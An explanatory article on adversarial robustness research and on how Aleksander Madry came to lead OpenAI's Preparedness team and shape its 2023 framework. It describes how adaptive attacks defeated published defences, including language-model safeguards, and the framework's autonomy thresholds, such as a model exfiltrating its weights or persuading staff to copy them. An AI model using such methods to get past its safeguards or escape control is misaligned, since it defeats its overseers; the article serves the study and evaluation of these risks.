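# Adversarial robustness research and the design of OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework

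## What do robustness researchers mean by a threat model and a worst case?

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps working when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it intensively in neural networks since 2013, and Aleksander Madry, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), became one of the field's best-known researchers. In October 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, put Madry in charge of a new team on catastrophic risks from AI. Two months later the company published its Preparedness Framework, under which it grades its models in four categories of risk and ties their release and further development to the grades. Comparing robustness research with the framework requires first understanding the research's vocabulary and working rules.

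### Adversarial examples and threat models

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. In the standard case, an image classifier, a program that assigns labels to pictures, labels a photograph correctly. An attacker then changes the photograph's pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and the classifier gives a different label, often with high confidence. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They were puzzled that networks which did so well on ordinary test images could fail on near-copies of those images. They tentatively suggested that such inputs are extremely rare, so a test set almost never contains one, yet lie close to practically every image in the set.

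Some authors use the term more broadly, for any input that an attacker designs to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles a normal one. Most papers on defences kept to the narrow sense, and researchers later disagreed about that choice.

Calling a model robust means little without specifying the attacker. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide that Madry co-wrote, treats it as an integral part of any defence. Some attackers are content with any wrong answer, while others need a particular one. A malware author, for example, wants a malicious program to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse mistake. Attackers' knowledge ranges from white-box access, where they know everything about the model, including its parameters, to black-box access, where they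 can at most send inputs and see the outputs. The guide assumes that the attacker knows how the defence works. This is Kerckhoffs' principle, which cryptographers have followed since the 1880s: a system's security may depend on a secret key, which is easy to replace, but not on a secret design. For images, the usual limit on an attacker's ability is a cap, written ε (epsilon), on how far each pixel may be changed.

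A precise threat model makes a defence falsifiable. Without one, critics either cannot refute the defence or can refute it trivially, since an attacker without limits can swap the picture for another. The threat model also limits what counts as a refutation. If researchers claim that a defence resists changes up to a certain size, an attack with larger changes may show that the defence has little practical use, but it does not disprove the claim.

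### The worst case and the average case

Ordinary testing measures how a model does on average over a sample of inputs. Worst-case evaluation judges a system by the most damaging case within a stated set, not by its average behaviour. Carlini and colleagues illustrate the gap with a system that fails once in a billion times. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of catching even one failure, so to the tester the system looks the same as one that never fails. Someone who searches for the failure on purpose may find it. (The Preparedness Framework has a rule of its own about a "worst known case".)

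The formula that made this idea standard in deep learning comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, where Madry's name has its Polish spelling. They wanted a model that solves

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. x is an input, such as an image, and y is its correct label. The attacker adds a change δ (delta) to x, and S is the set of all changes that the threat model allows. θ (theta) stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. L is the loss, a measure of how wrong the model's answer is. The inner "max" gives the highest loss that any allowed change can cause for each input. 𝔼 is the average of that highest loss over 𝒟, the distribution from which inputs and labels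 come. The outer "min" means finding the parameters that make this average as small as possible.

The formula is attractive because it covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. If the loss stays close to zero for every change in S, no attack within S can succeed. The formula gives no guarantee outside S. It is also only partly a worst case, because it takes the worst change to each input but then averages over inputs, as Gilmer, Adams and colleagues pointed out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018). A model can therefore score well and still have some inputs on which an attacker always succeeds.

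A classifier with two inputs is enough to show how far the worst case can be from the average. Suppose it multiplies the first input by 2 and the second by −1 and adds the results. A positive score means "yes" and a negative one means "no". At the point (0.5, 0.5), the score is 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the answer is yes. If an attacker can move each input by up to 0.2, the most damaging choice is to push each input against the sign of its weight, lowering the first to 0.3 and raising the second to 0.7. The score becomes 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, a drop of 0.6, and the answer changes to no. Lecture notes from MIT give the general rule that the largest possible shift is the cap on each input's change times the sum of the weights, ignoring their signs, which here is 0.2 × (2 + 1) = 0.6.

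Random changes within the same limits raise the score as often as they lower it and cancel out on average. If a tester drew them evenly from within those limits, the answer would flip about once in 64 tries.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy showed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the gap between worst-case and random changes widens as the number of inputs grows. If a model's score is the sum of a thousand inputs with weights of 1 or −1, and each input can change by at most 0.01, an attacker can shift the score by 10 by making every change push it in the same direction. Random changes of 0.01 up or down typically shift it by about 0.3. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6% got 99% of them wrong after the worst permitted change. Goodfellow and colleagues also found that training on random noise was poor preparation for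 an attack. Networks trained on randomly altered digits still misclassified 86 to 90% of adversarial examples, compared with about 18% for a network trained on adversarial examples.

### Why a failed attack proves little

In the two-input case, the worst change takes one line of arithmetic to find. For a neural network, the exact calculation is usually impractical, so testers have to search. Most of their attacks follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. Any failure found this way is real, but the attack may miss others, so it gives only an upper bound on robustness. If a model still labels 60% of images correctly under one attack, its worst-case accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might reduce the measured accuracy to 10%.

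Mathematical proof can supply the missing lower bound. Carlini and colleagues preferred proofs where they were available, but noted in 2019 that such proofs covered only specific examples and were often computationally infeasible even for modestly sized networks. In practice, defenders bear the heavier burden of proof, because they have to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker has to find only one that does.

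*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The papers claimed that all nine were robust against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The vulnerable inputs still existed, but these defences deprived standard attacks of the useful gradients they need to find them. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

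One of their techniques was simple. Several defences ran each image through a cleaning step that had no usable gradient before classifying it. Because a cleaned image looks almost the same as the original, the attackers ran the step as normal but computed the gradient as if it changed nothing. The resulting direction was slightly off, but it was accurate enough for the attack to work over many small changes to the image.

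The two remaining defences both trained the model on adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for one of them, the method of Mądry and colleagues. Under attack, a network trained with that method still labelled only 47% of a standard set of small colour photographs correctly, which counted as success in 2018.

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it has to beat. By 2020, most researchers proposing a defence knew they were supposed to try one. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini, Madry and a fourth author (2020) nevertheless got past thirteen more defences from leading conferences, all of which had been tested with adaptive attacks by the researchers who proposed them. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, and the team concluded that nobody can automate this kind of test because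 each defence needs an attack tuned to it.

### The 2019 rules

Carlini and colleagues published their guide between these two rounds of broken defences, and it reads like a response to the first. They ask anyone who proposes a defence to try as hard as possible to defeat it once it is finished. Running well-known attacks with their default settings is weak evidence that a defence works, since other researchers tuned those settings on earlier defences. The evaluator should assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will spend whatever time the best attack requires.

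Much of the guide consists of checks on the attack itself, because an attack may fail if someone has set it up badly. An attacker with no limit on the size of the changes must succeed every time; otherwise, the attack is faulty. An attacker who knows the model's parameters should do at least as well as one who does not. If doubling the number of search steps changes the result, the search stopped too early. Testers who use several attacks should count an input as safe only if it survives all of them, instead of reporting an average for each attack. They also have to report accuracy on ordinary inputs, because a defence that ruins normal performance may be useless.

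The guide also asks authors to release their full source code and the exact model they tested, so that others can check their results. This was partly for a practical reason, since Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding other people's defences as testing them. Mądry and colleagues had already gone further in 2017, when they published their code and invited the research community to attack their networks in an open challenge.

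Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and warn that a completely ineffective defence could satisfy every item on it.

### Were the attackers realistic?

Another complaint was that the attackers in these papers did not resemble real attackers. Gilmer and colleagues surveyed the literature on defences and found that nearly all of the papers assumed the same game, in which the attacker receives a random image, may alter it only slightly, and wins if the label changes. They called such games "toy" games with no link to any specific security concern.

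Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need to make an imperceptible change, and did not find one. In their best-known example, an attacker who wants to cause a crash at a junction can put a bag over the stop sign or knock it down. This is far easier than the attack many papers imagined, in which the sign is altered so subtly that only a self-driving car misreads it, and the attacker has no reason to be subtle. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over. Similarly, people who stream pay-per-view boxing get it past a copyright filter by cropping the picture or filming a television screen, and their viewers do not mind the visible changes.

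They also tested the digit classifier of Mądry and colleagues, which nobody had yet broken under its own threat model. They altered only the background, by as much as they liked. A person could still read the digits, but the classifier had no robustness to this attack. A randomly drawn line across the image also fooled it, typically within six tries. These changes lay far outside the set S, so they did not refute the original claims, but they show how narrow a formally correct guarantee can be.

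Carlini and colleagues conceded much of this in 2019, writing that the small-change threat model is highly limited and does not match real threats well. They still considered it a necessary test, though not a sufficient one, because a model that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom. They also argued that a precisely defined problem lets researchers measure progress. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of both papers, argued that it is usually too optimistic to assume that no attacker will ever appear and too pessimistic to assume that one always will, so developers should estimate the conditions their model will face. By one such estimate, a particular defence was worth the loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

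The reply is a good argument for studying small changes as a research problem. It does not show that solving this problem would make a deployed system secure, and Carlini and colleagues did not use it to argue that. Neither side disputed the need for a threat model. Gilmer and colleagues wanted better ones, preferably based on attacks that people have carried out against real systems.

### From image classifiers to language models

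The field has since shifted much of its attention to large language models and adopted further terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines red teaming as a systematic search by dedicated people or teams for a system's vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, give offensive cyber operations and strong manipulation skills as examples, and want the results to inform decisions about training, deployment and security. Capability elicitation uses prompts, tools or further training to bring out the most a model can do.

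Threat models are harder to write for language models than for image classifiers. A change to a photograph can be measured against the original, but any text at all may be an attack on a language model, and "harmful output" has no formal definition. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add in *Position* that retraining the model has become a serious method of attack. Retraining an image classifier to make mistakes would have been pointless, because the attacker would only have wrecked the model. But someone who wants dangerous information from a language model does not care what else the retraining spoils. Automated searches used to find the best attacks, but now human experts often do.

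Defences still fail against attacks designed for them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 recent defences for language models, with success rates above 90% for most of them. The original papers had mostly reported rates near zero. In August 2026, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* treated this pattern as a constraint on the design of its tests. Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case, and even the old problem of defending against small changes to images remains largely unsolved.

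Five working habits run through this literature. No single paper lists them in this form, but Madry and his co-authors practised or recommended all of them before 2023:

1. Name the attacker: write down what the attacker wants, knows and is able to do before testing starts.
2. Judge by the worst case within that description, however good the average looks.
3. Attack with the best methods available and with full knowledge of the defence.
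4. Treat a failed attack as weak evidence, since a stronger one may succeed.
5. Let outsiders attack, and give them the code and the model they need to do it.

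## How did an MIT professor come to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team?

Madry came to adversarial robustness from theoretical computer science only after 2015. His later moves from MIT to OpenAI and then to head of the Preparedness team are mostly on record, but OpenAI gave no reason for choosing him in its announcement of the team.

### From graph algorithms to neural networks

Madry comes from Wrocław in Poland, where he enrolled in computer science because he wanted to program his own video games. According to MIT News' *Doing machine learning the right way*, a few classes in the theory of algorithms changed his plans. He took a double degree in computer science and physics, then completed a doctorate at MIT in 2011 with a prize-winning thesis on graph algorithms. After a year at Microsoft Research and three years teaching at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, he joined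 the MIT faculty in 2015.

Graph algorithms solve problems about networks, such as maximum flow, which is the problem of finding how much a network can carry from one point to another when each link has a limited capacity. In a 2011 paper, Madry and four colleagues found a faster way to approximate the answer by treating the network as an electrical circuit. Their algorithm calculates how current would spread through the links, raises the resistance most on the links that carry too much, and repeats. One of the four, Paul Christiano, later became a well-known AI alignment researcher.

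Mądry's web page also lists a paper from that year on the k-server problem. For example, a dispatcher with k repair vans learns of each breakdown only when it happens, and must send a van to each one while keeping the total distance driven short. Theorists compare a method's distance with the shortest possible for someone who knew every breakdown in advance, using the least favourable sequence of breakdowns. Mądry was therefore judging methods by their worst case years before he worked on neural networks. Most people who study algorithms do the same, so this reflects his discipline more than him personally.

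He became interested in machine learning shortly after returning to MIT, and wanted to know whether the excitement about deep learning had a scientific basis. The method got results, he told MIT News, but "no one actually understood how and why". Jakub Pachocki, another Polish theorist who had worked on flows in networks, had the same complaint. In the interview *Wewnętrzny monolog naszych maszyn! Moja droga*, Pachocki (2025) recalled that the two spent a lot of time together while he was at Harvard, and wondered whether they could build a better theory. Pachocki then left for OpenAI, where he has worked since 2017 and, as Science in Poland reported, led the development of GPT-4.

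Madry stayed at MIT, and in 2017 his group published its method of training networks against the worst permitted change to each input. The group then investigated why adversarial examples exist and found that a classifier may tell cats from dogs by features that mean nothing to a person. Altering only those features can make it mistake a cat for a dog. Madry saw this as evidence that people were wrong to think of such models as superhuman, because the models had not solved the problem their makers had set them.

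By 2020 much of the group's work involved no attacker. Several papers from 2020 and 2021 deal with ordinary failures of image classifiers, such as relying on a picture's background or misclassifying kinds of images that were missing from their training data. "Robustness researcher" is a fair description of Madry in these years if the term covers such failures as well as attacks. He also kept publishing on network flows, founded the MIT Center for Deployable Machine Learning with colleagues, and co-led the university's AI Policy Forum.

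### A grant for robustness as AI safety

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on potential risks from advanced AI, had already connected this research with catastrophic risk. It recommended $1,430,000 over three years for Madry's research on adversarial robustness "as a means to improve AI safety".

Open Philanthropy used the same phrase for grants to two of his co-authors on the 2017 paper. It recommended $330,792 for Dimitris Tsipras at Stanford University, and Good Ventures, its partner foundation, lists $730,000 for Ludwig Schmidt at the University of Washington. The three grants total almost $2.5 million, which suggests that the funder was supporting a line of research and not only one professor.

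The notices are the clearest documents from before Madry joined OpenAI that link his academic work to catastrophic risk, though they do not explain how robustness would make advanced AI safer. They record a funder's judgement, which OpenAI may not have shared.

### The move to OpenAI

Madry joined OpenAI in May 2023, according to press reports. That date is consistent with his web page, which lists an algorithms course at MIT for spring 2023, and with Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Is Starting a New Team to Reduce Risk From Future AI* (2023), which reported on 26 October that he had been working at OpenAI while on leave from the university. He kept his professorship. It is unclear what he worked on at OpenAI before October, or whether the company already had the new team in mind when he arrived.

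OpenAI announced the team on that same Thursday in October, a few days before the British government's summit on AI safety, as part of its contribution to the summit. The team was to bring together capability assessment, evaluations and internal red teaming for models ranging from those due in the near future to those with "AGI-level capabilities". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is the company's term for the human-level or better systems it aims to build.

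In its announcement of the team, OpenAI asked how dangerous frontier models are when people misuse them, now and in the future, and what malicious actors could do with a model if they stole its weights, or parameters. Anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards. OpenAI also assigned the team to write a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", which became the Preparedness Framework, and named four categories of risk that remained in the framework with small changes of wording.

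Outsiders could take part through a competition. OpenAI offered $25,000 in credits for using its models to each of up to ten people who identified less obvious ways of causing a catastrophe with AI, and said it would look for recruits among the best entrants. It received hundreds of submissions. About 70% of the entrants stressed the models' potential to make malicious actors more persuasive, while the winning entries included interference with patients' medication and with aircraft radio. OpenAI was looking for threat models, whereas Madry's group had invited people in 2017 to attack its finished networks.

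### Three safety teams

OpenAI already had two safety teams when it created Preparedness. It had set up one of them, Superalignment, only a few months earlier, in July 2023, to work out how people could keep control of AI far more capable than themselves. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led that team. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI promised Superalignment 20% of its existing computing resources. The announcement of Preparedness contained no comparable pledge. The other team, Safety Systems, dealt with the misuse of OpenAI's products.

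In *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a talk dated 9 December, Madry (2023) distinguished OpenAI's safety teams by who does the harm and how. Safety Systems worried about bad people exploiting OpenAI's systems, while Superalignment worried about bad AIs doing bad things to people. Preparedness covered the remaining case, "bad people doing bad things with AI". The team would measure and track the current level of risk, forecast how it would change, and work out the procedures and partnerships needed to protect against it.

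Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk*, published nine days later, divided the same teams' work by time. According to the article, the first team handled current tools, Superalignment handled future systems with abilities beyond those of humans, and Preparedness covered the period in between, evaluating the most powerful models as the company developed and introduced them.

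The second account fits the team's intended work better. Madry's version barely distinguishes Safety Systems from Preparedness, since both deal with people who misuse AI. It also has no obvious place for model autonomy, one of the four risk categories, which concerns what an AI system might do by itself. Dividing the work by time avoids both problems, because a team that tests each new model before release can look for misuse and autonomy in the same round of tests. But Madry was giving a short recruiting talk and probably did not mean to draw an exact boundary.

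### Resignation and return

Three weeks after the announcement, on Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Madry, the head of the Preparedness team, resigned that night, along with Pachocki, by then the company's director of research, and Szymon Sidor, a researcher there for seven years. The Information learned of the resignations from several people and interpreted the departures as a sign of how disappointed some employees were at Altman's removal.

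The same report mentioned long-running divisions within OpenAI over safety practices. Those divisions were not simply between safety staff and everyone else. Sutskever, the joint head of Superalignment, sat on the board that removed Altman, and Madry, the head of Preparedness, quit within hours of the removal. Madry's opinion of the board's reasons is not known.

The crisis lasted four days, according to Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO*. In that time the company went through two replacement chief executives, and nearly all of its employees threatened to leave. The board formally reinstated Altman on 29 November, according to Metz (2023) in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. On his return, Altman and Taylor, the new board chair, published their messages to staff. Altman wrote that he was happy "Jakub, Szymon, and Aleksander" had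 rejoined, so Madry was away for twelve days at most.

On 6 December, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) told a US Senate forum on AI that OpenAI had launched the team because AI development was accelerating across the industry and the company wanted to redouble its work on catastrophic risk. Three days later, in his talk, Mądry said that OpenAI was putting the finishing touches to the framework and that the whole company had helped to shape the part on governance.

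OpenAI published it on Monday 18 December, a month after his resignation and less than eight weeks after it had announced the team.

### A team of four

Axios reported on publication day that the team had four members, including Madry, and that he hoped to expand it to between 15 and 20, about the size of each of the other two safety teams.

There seems to be no official list of the four, but colleagues mentioned some names. When OpenAI announced the team, an employee writing as leopold recommended it on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site popular with people who worry about catastrophic risks. He praised its early members "Tejal and Kevin". Tejal is Tejal Patwardhan. In his December talk, Madry mentioned "Todor and Kevin" and thanked Kevin for the team's mascot. Todor is probably Todor Markov, whom Fortune (2024) later listed among safety researchers who had left the company.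 With Madry, that makes four names, the number Axios gave. It is a reasonable guess that these were the four, although one of them could have joined or left between October and December.

A team this small would have needed a lot of help to write the framework and build tests for four kinds of catastrophe in eight weeks. Madry's remark about the whole company applies here too. The framework came out under his leadership, but that alone does not show which parts were his.

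### Why Madry?

OpenAI's announcement introduces him with the words "Led by Aleksander Madry" and then describes the team's tasks. His Senate statement explains why the company wanted such a team, but not why it wanted him.

Madry had ties to OpenAI's research leadership. Pachocki had known him since before 2017 and was director of research by November 2023. Madry, Pachocki and Sidor resigned on the same night, and Science in Poland named all three, along with the co-founder Wojciech Zaremba, as Poles in senior positions at OpenAI. These connections could explain how the company came to know Madry. But Pachocki, in his account of the friendship, does not give it as the reason for the appointment, and OpenAI's researchers would have known of a professor with Madry's publications anyway.

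Madry may also have helped create the job he held. When The Information reported his move to another role in July 2024, it wrote that he had set up the team, and in his December talk he called it "a new team I'm building". In a recording Forbes published of a 2024 event at MIT, he said he had been part of the impetus for creating the framework. These accounts don't establish whether the first proposal came from him, Altman or someone else.

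At the same event, the host's co-interviewer, also an MIT professor, passed on a joke that OpenAI had invented the scare about AGI as an excuse to start a theory group with Madry in charge. Madry denied it. Asked more seriously how his research related to AI risk, he said that his specific results might not apply directly. He thought his background still helped, because it had taught him to think about the technology in a structured way and he was comfortable in very technical conversations about how the models work and what risks follow. His answer, given months after he took the job, is the closest thing on record to an explanation of why he was suited to it.

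## What did the 2023 framework require, and what did early readers object to?

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) is a 27-page set of rules for grading the company's most capable models by the catastrophes they could make possible. A model's grades determine how tightly OpenAI must guard it, whether OpenAI may release it, and whether development may continue. The document's three parts cover the categories of risk, the scorecard that records the grades, and governance. OpenAI expected to revise this beta version, which opens by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic risks from AI has "fallen far short of where we ...".

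In Bloomberg's *OpenAI says board can overrule CEO on safety of new AI releases*, Madry said the guidelines formalised many processes that OpenAI had followed for models it had already released. He said he and his team had worked out the details over the previous couple of months, with feedback from others in the company. This account gives the team more credit than he gave it in a talk nine days earlier, when he stressed the whole company's part in the governance rules.

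Early readers mostly welcomed the document. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed it part by part in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* and found that it "exceeded expectations". He compared it with the Responsible Scaling Policy of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, which had publicly committed to add safeguards or stop if its models reached stated levels of dangerous capability. He thought both companies had made real and costly commitments. He also thought neither document was adequate yet, and that neither company claimed otherwise. Tejal Patwardhan of the Preparedness team had boasted that OpenAI would "ship so hard on safety". Mowshowitz was not ready to go that far, but he called the framework a large move in the right direction, especially if OpenAI honoured its spirit as well as its letter.

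VentureBeat's *OpenAI announces Preparedness Framework to track and mitigate AI risks* called OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies a "significant step forward" but preferred Anthropic's, because OpenAI's was looser and left more to human judgement. It said that Anthropic's policy defined levels, while OpenAI's had general thresholds that merely trigger reviews. This understates the strictness of OpenAI's framework, which defines four levels for each category and forbids release or further development above stated levels. The criticism about human judgement applies much better to the framework's rules on who makes decisions.

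### Which harms count

OpenAI defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severe harm or death to many people, though it doesn't specify how many. The definition includes existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

The framework doesn't cover anything below that line, and some readers objected to this choice. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, called the framework a step forward but criticized its categories for focusing on unlikely, long-term outcomes. It asked the Preparedness team to promptly add categories for problems that already affected OpenAI's models, such as social bias and factual errors.

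OpenAI had anticipated the complaint. It described the framework as just one part of its approach to safety, alongside separate work on bias, false statements by models and everyday misuse. This answers the charge that the company was ignoring present harms, but the framework still doesn't give those harms the kind of grade called for in the article, one that could block a release.

### Four categories, four grades

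The four tracked risk categories are cybersecurity, CBRN (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats), persuasion, and model autonomy. All four had precedents in earlier work on AI risk. OpenAI described them as the smallest set of "tripwires" needed to cover every catastrophe it could reasonably envision. Persuasion includes deception, and autonomy includes a model's ability to copy itself or do AI research. OpenAI acknowledged that the categories probably interact and that it had grouped some risks for convenience. It kept the categories separate so that specialists could build tests for each one and problems in one area could be fixed with targeted remedies instead of disruptive general ones.

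Every category has the same four grades, from Low, which means the risk is not yet a significant problem, to Critical, the maximum level of concern. OpenAI called its thresholds for Medium and above speculative.

Cybersecurity shows how the grades rise. An exploit is a way to attack a system through a software flaw, and a zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's makers have had no time to fix.

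| Grade | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | It helps attackers, if at all, only with work other than programming, such as translation or data analysis, and cannot meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. | Attackers need such help, but the skills are not very specialised. |
| Medium | It makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by saving more than a factor of two in time. | Skill in carrying out attacks is scarce, and people generally learn it from experience. |
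| High | With tools, it finds valuable exploits against well-defended targets and shows that they work, without human help. Alternatively, it carries out such an operation from start to finish once someone gives it a detailed strategy. | Attackers at many levels of skill could use exploits that are now rare. |
| Critical | With tools, it finds and builds working zero-day exploits of every severity, in all software projects, without human help. Alternatively, it devises and carries out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from a general goal alone. | A single actor could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own. |

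The most common objection was that the upper thresholds were too high. Mowshowitz described a hypothetical model just short of High in cybersecurity. Many people with ordinary skill could use it to carry out high-value attacks that were previously beyond them, as long as they helped it repeatedly. Because it would need that help, it would count as Medium, and OpenAI could release it. Mowshowitz thought releasing it would call for caution but would not obviously be wrong, since defenders would get the model too.

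He also thought the Critical threshold was too demanding. A model that could break into most software but not all of it would not meet the first definition, so he proposed replacing "all software projects" with a majority, or even a substantial percentage. He thought a model that did meet the definition might be able to take control of the systems civilisation runs on, and he was not comfortable with anyone even training one. Still, he considered the cybersecurity thresholds good compared with the others.

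Another early reader praised the framework on the day it appeared but withdrew most of that praise a day later, fearing that a system could plausibly kill everyone without reaching Critical in any category. The reader still liked the framework's structure and preferred it to having no framework.

A model reaches High in the CBRN category if it enables an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gives someone with basic training, such as an introductory university course in biology, enough help to create a known one. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that American health authorities place in their most serious class, or if it gives anyone enough help to create a known threat. It also reaches Critical if, when connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a threat without human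 intervention. OpenAI considered who could create a threat as well as how severe it would be. A model that helps existing experts create known threats rates only Medium, because there are few such experts and they already know a great deal.

Mowshowitz thought that two of the three steps from High to Critical were very small. He estimated that a few billion people could get through the relevant parts of an introductory course in six months with GPT-4 and a digital textbook, so he saw little difference between "basic training" and "anyone". He also expected that a model able to help an expert with one new threat could help a dedicated expert with a much worse one. Only full automation seemed to him a useful extra threshold. If he was right, a model might pass from High to Critical with little warning, and the higher grade would add less protection than it appears to.

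For persuasion, OpenAI graded a model by the best human persuasion it could supply at almost no cost. A model was rated High if its output was as persuasive as "a country-wide change agent", with the potential to affect elections dramatically, and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their natural interest. The Decoder's *How OpenAI aims to prevent catastrophic AI risks* quoted Sam Altman's earlier prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence.

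Mowshowitz found the persuasion category the vaguest and marked it "incomplete". He wanted to know how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under which conditions. He suggested a numerical scale, on which he would have put GPT-4 at about 1.5, between Low and Medium. He also pointed out that the grades compare a model with an op-ed or a conversation with a stranger, whereas a model might tailor its case to each person over a long period. He thought that no conversation with a Critical model would be safe, and that OpenAI should probably delete such a model.

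A model reaches High in autonomy when it can do open-ended, unfamiliar machine-learning work on a company's real code that would be a significant step towards models improving themselves. It reaches Critical if it can survive and copy itself profitably in the outside world with minimal instruction, get its own weights out past existing security, or do AI research fully autonomously, such as finding and confirming a way to train models with half the computing power. OpenAI warned that such research could lead to an "intelligence explosion", in which a system keeps getting better at improving itself and gains abilities faster than people can react.

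Mowshowitz considered autonomy probably the most important of the four risk categories, and he objected to both its High and Critical thresholds. He called each route to Critical a "five-alarm fire" and thought development should have ended well before that point. He would have halted it at High, at least while so little was known about controlling such systems.

OpenAI wrote that its list of four risk categories was "almost certainly not exhaustive" and set up a continuing workstream for "unknown unknowns", kinds of catastrophic risk that nobody had yet identified. The Preparedness team would follow research and observed misuse, and argue for new categories as they emerged. In his talk, Madry called the guiding principle "paranoia", because even careful tests for the obvious dangers can miss others. He expected some dangers to become apparent only after release, when many people used a model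 in ways his team would not have thought of.

Mowshowitz welcomed the workstream but worried that it would not be enough, since he expected unidentified risks to be the most important ones. He suggested adding a category for general capability and economic value, reasoning that companies face pressure to hand decisions over to a very useful model even if it scores low on every specific danger.

### Grading the worst known case

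OpenAI grades each model twice in every category, once without its safeguards (pre-mitigation) and once with them (post-mitigation). Safeguards, or mitigations, include training the model to refuse certain requests, removing dangerous material from its training data and restricting access to trusted users. OpenAI uses the pre-mitigation grade to judge how well it has to protect the model from theft and how much its safeguards have to reduce the danger. The post-mitigation grade is an estimate of the danger that remains.

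Mowshowitz approved of grading models without their safeguards. A thief would have the model without safeguards, and safeguards might work less well than their makers believed. Such grades also give an idea of the danger from competitors' models, particularly those whose weights anyone can download.

OpenAI committed to testing a "worst known case" to find the pre-mitigation grade. Evaluators would use prompts tailored to the task to get as much as possible from the base model. They would also test versions without mitigations that had been fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse, such as cyberattacks. A test of the ordinary product could miss abilities that refusals hide or that a little extra training would bring out.

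The word "known" matters because the grade depends on what the evaluators have thought to try. OpenAI gave a hypothetical example in which the team discovers a much more effective way of prompting. Because of this discovery alone, the team revises its forecast for a model still in training and expects it to reach Critical in cybersecurity within six months.

For the post-mitigation grade, evaluators would again look for the worst known case using the best known elicitation techniques, but with the safeguards on. OpenAI did not specify how hard evaluators should try to get around those safeguards, or whether they could retrain the model to do so.

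Madry said in IBJ's *OpenAI lays out plan for dealing with dangers of AI* that he wanted evaluators who would ask, "How can I be most ingenious in my evilness?" In his talk, he also put the burden of proof on whoever finds a model safe, saying that anyone who claims a risk is not yet real "better be very confident" of their grounds.

The framework called for testing before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change in ability. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests after any major advance in algorithms and whenever effective compute more than doubled. Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training efficiency. Anthropic, as Mowshowitz noted, had promised a check only at every fourfold increase, which would trigger about half as many tests. He called OpenAI's shorter interval "great".

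His reservation was that no small team of evaluators, however skilled, would find everything that people across the internet would find after a release. A developer should therefore assume that others will get more out of a model than the developer's tests did, and set its thresholds low enough to allow for that. OpenAI promised forecasts but did not commit to treating a model that came close to High as if it had reached High.

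### A scorecard without results

The scorecard is a table with one column for the grade before mitigations and one for the grade after. The version printed in the framework has a row for each of the four categories and a fifth for unknown unknowns. Persuasion and model autonomy fall from Medium to Low, and the other three rows are Low in both columns.

OpenAI labelled the table of grades a template and stated that none of the details came from real evaluations. The sample tests for these grades have placeholders such as "X%" where results would go. In one, participants in a hacking contest use a version of ChatGPT that can run commands, and evaluators measure how much their scores improve. In others, a model tries to buy server space, complete freelance jobs or persuade OpenAI's employees to copy its weights to a new location.

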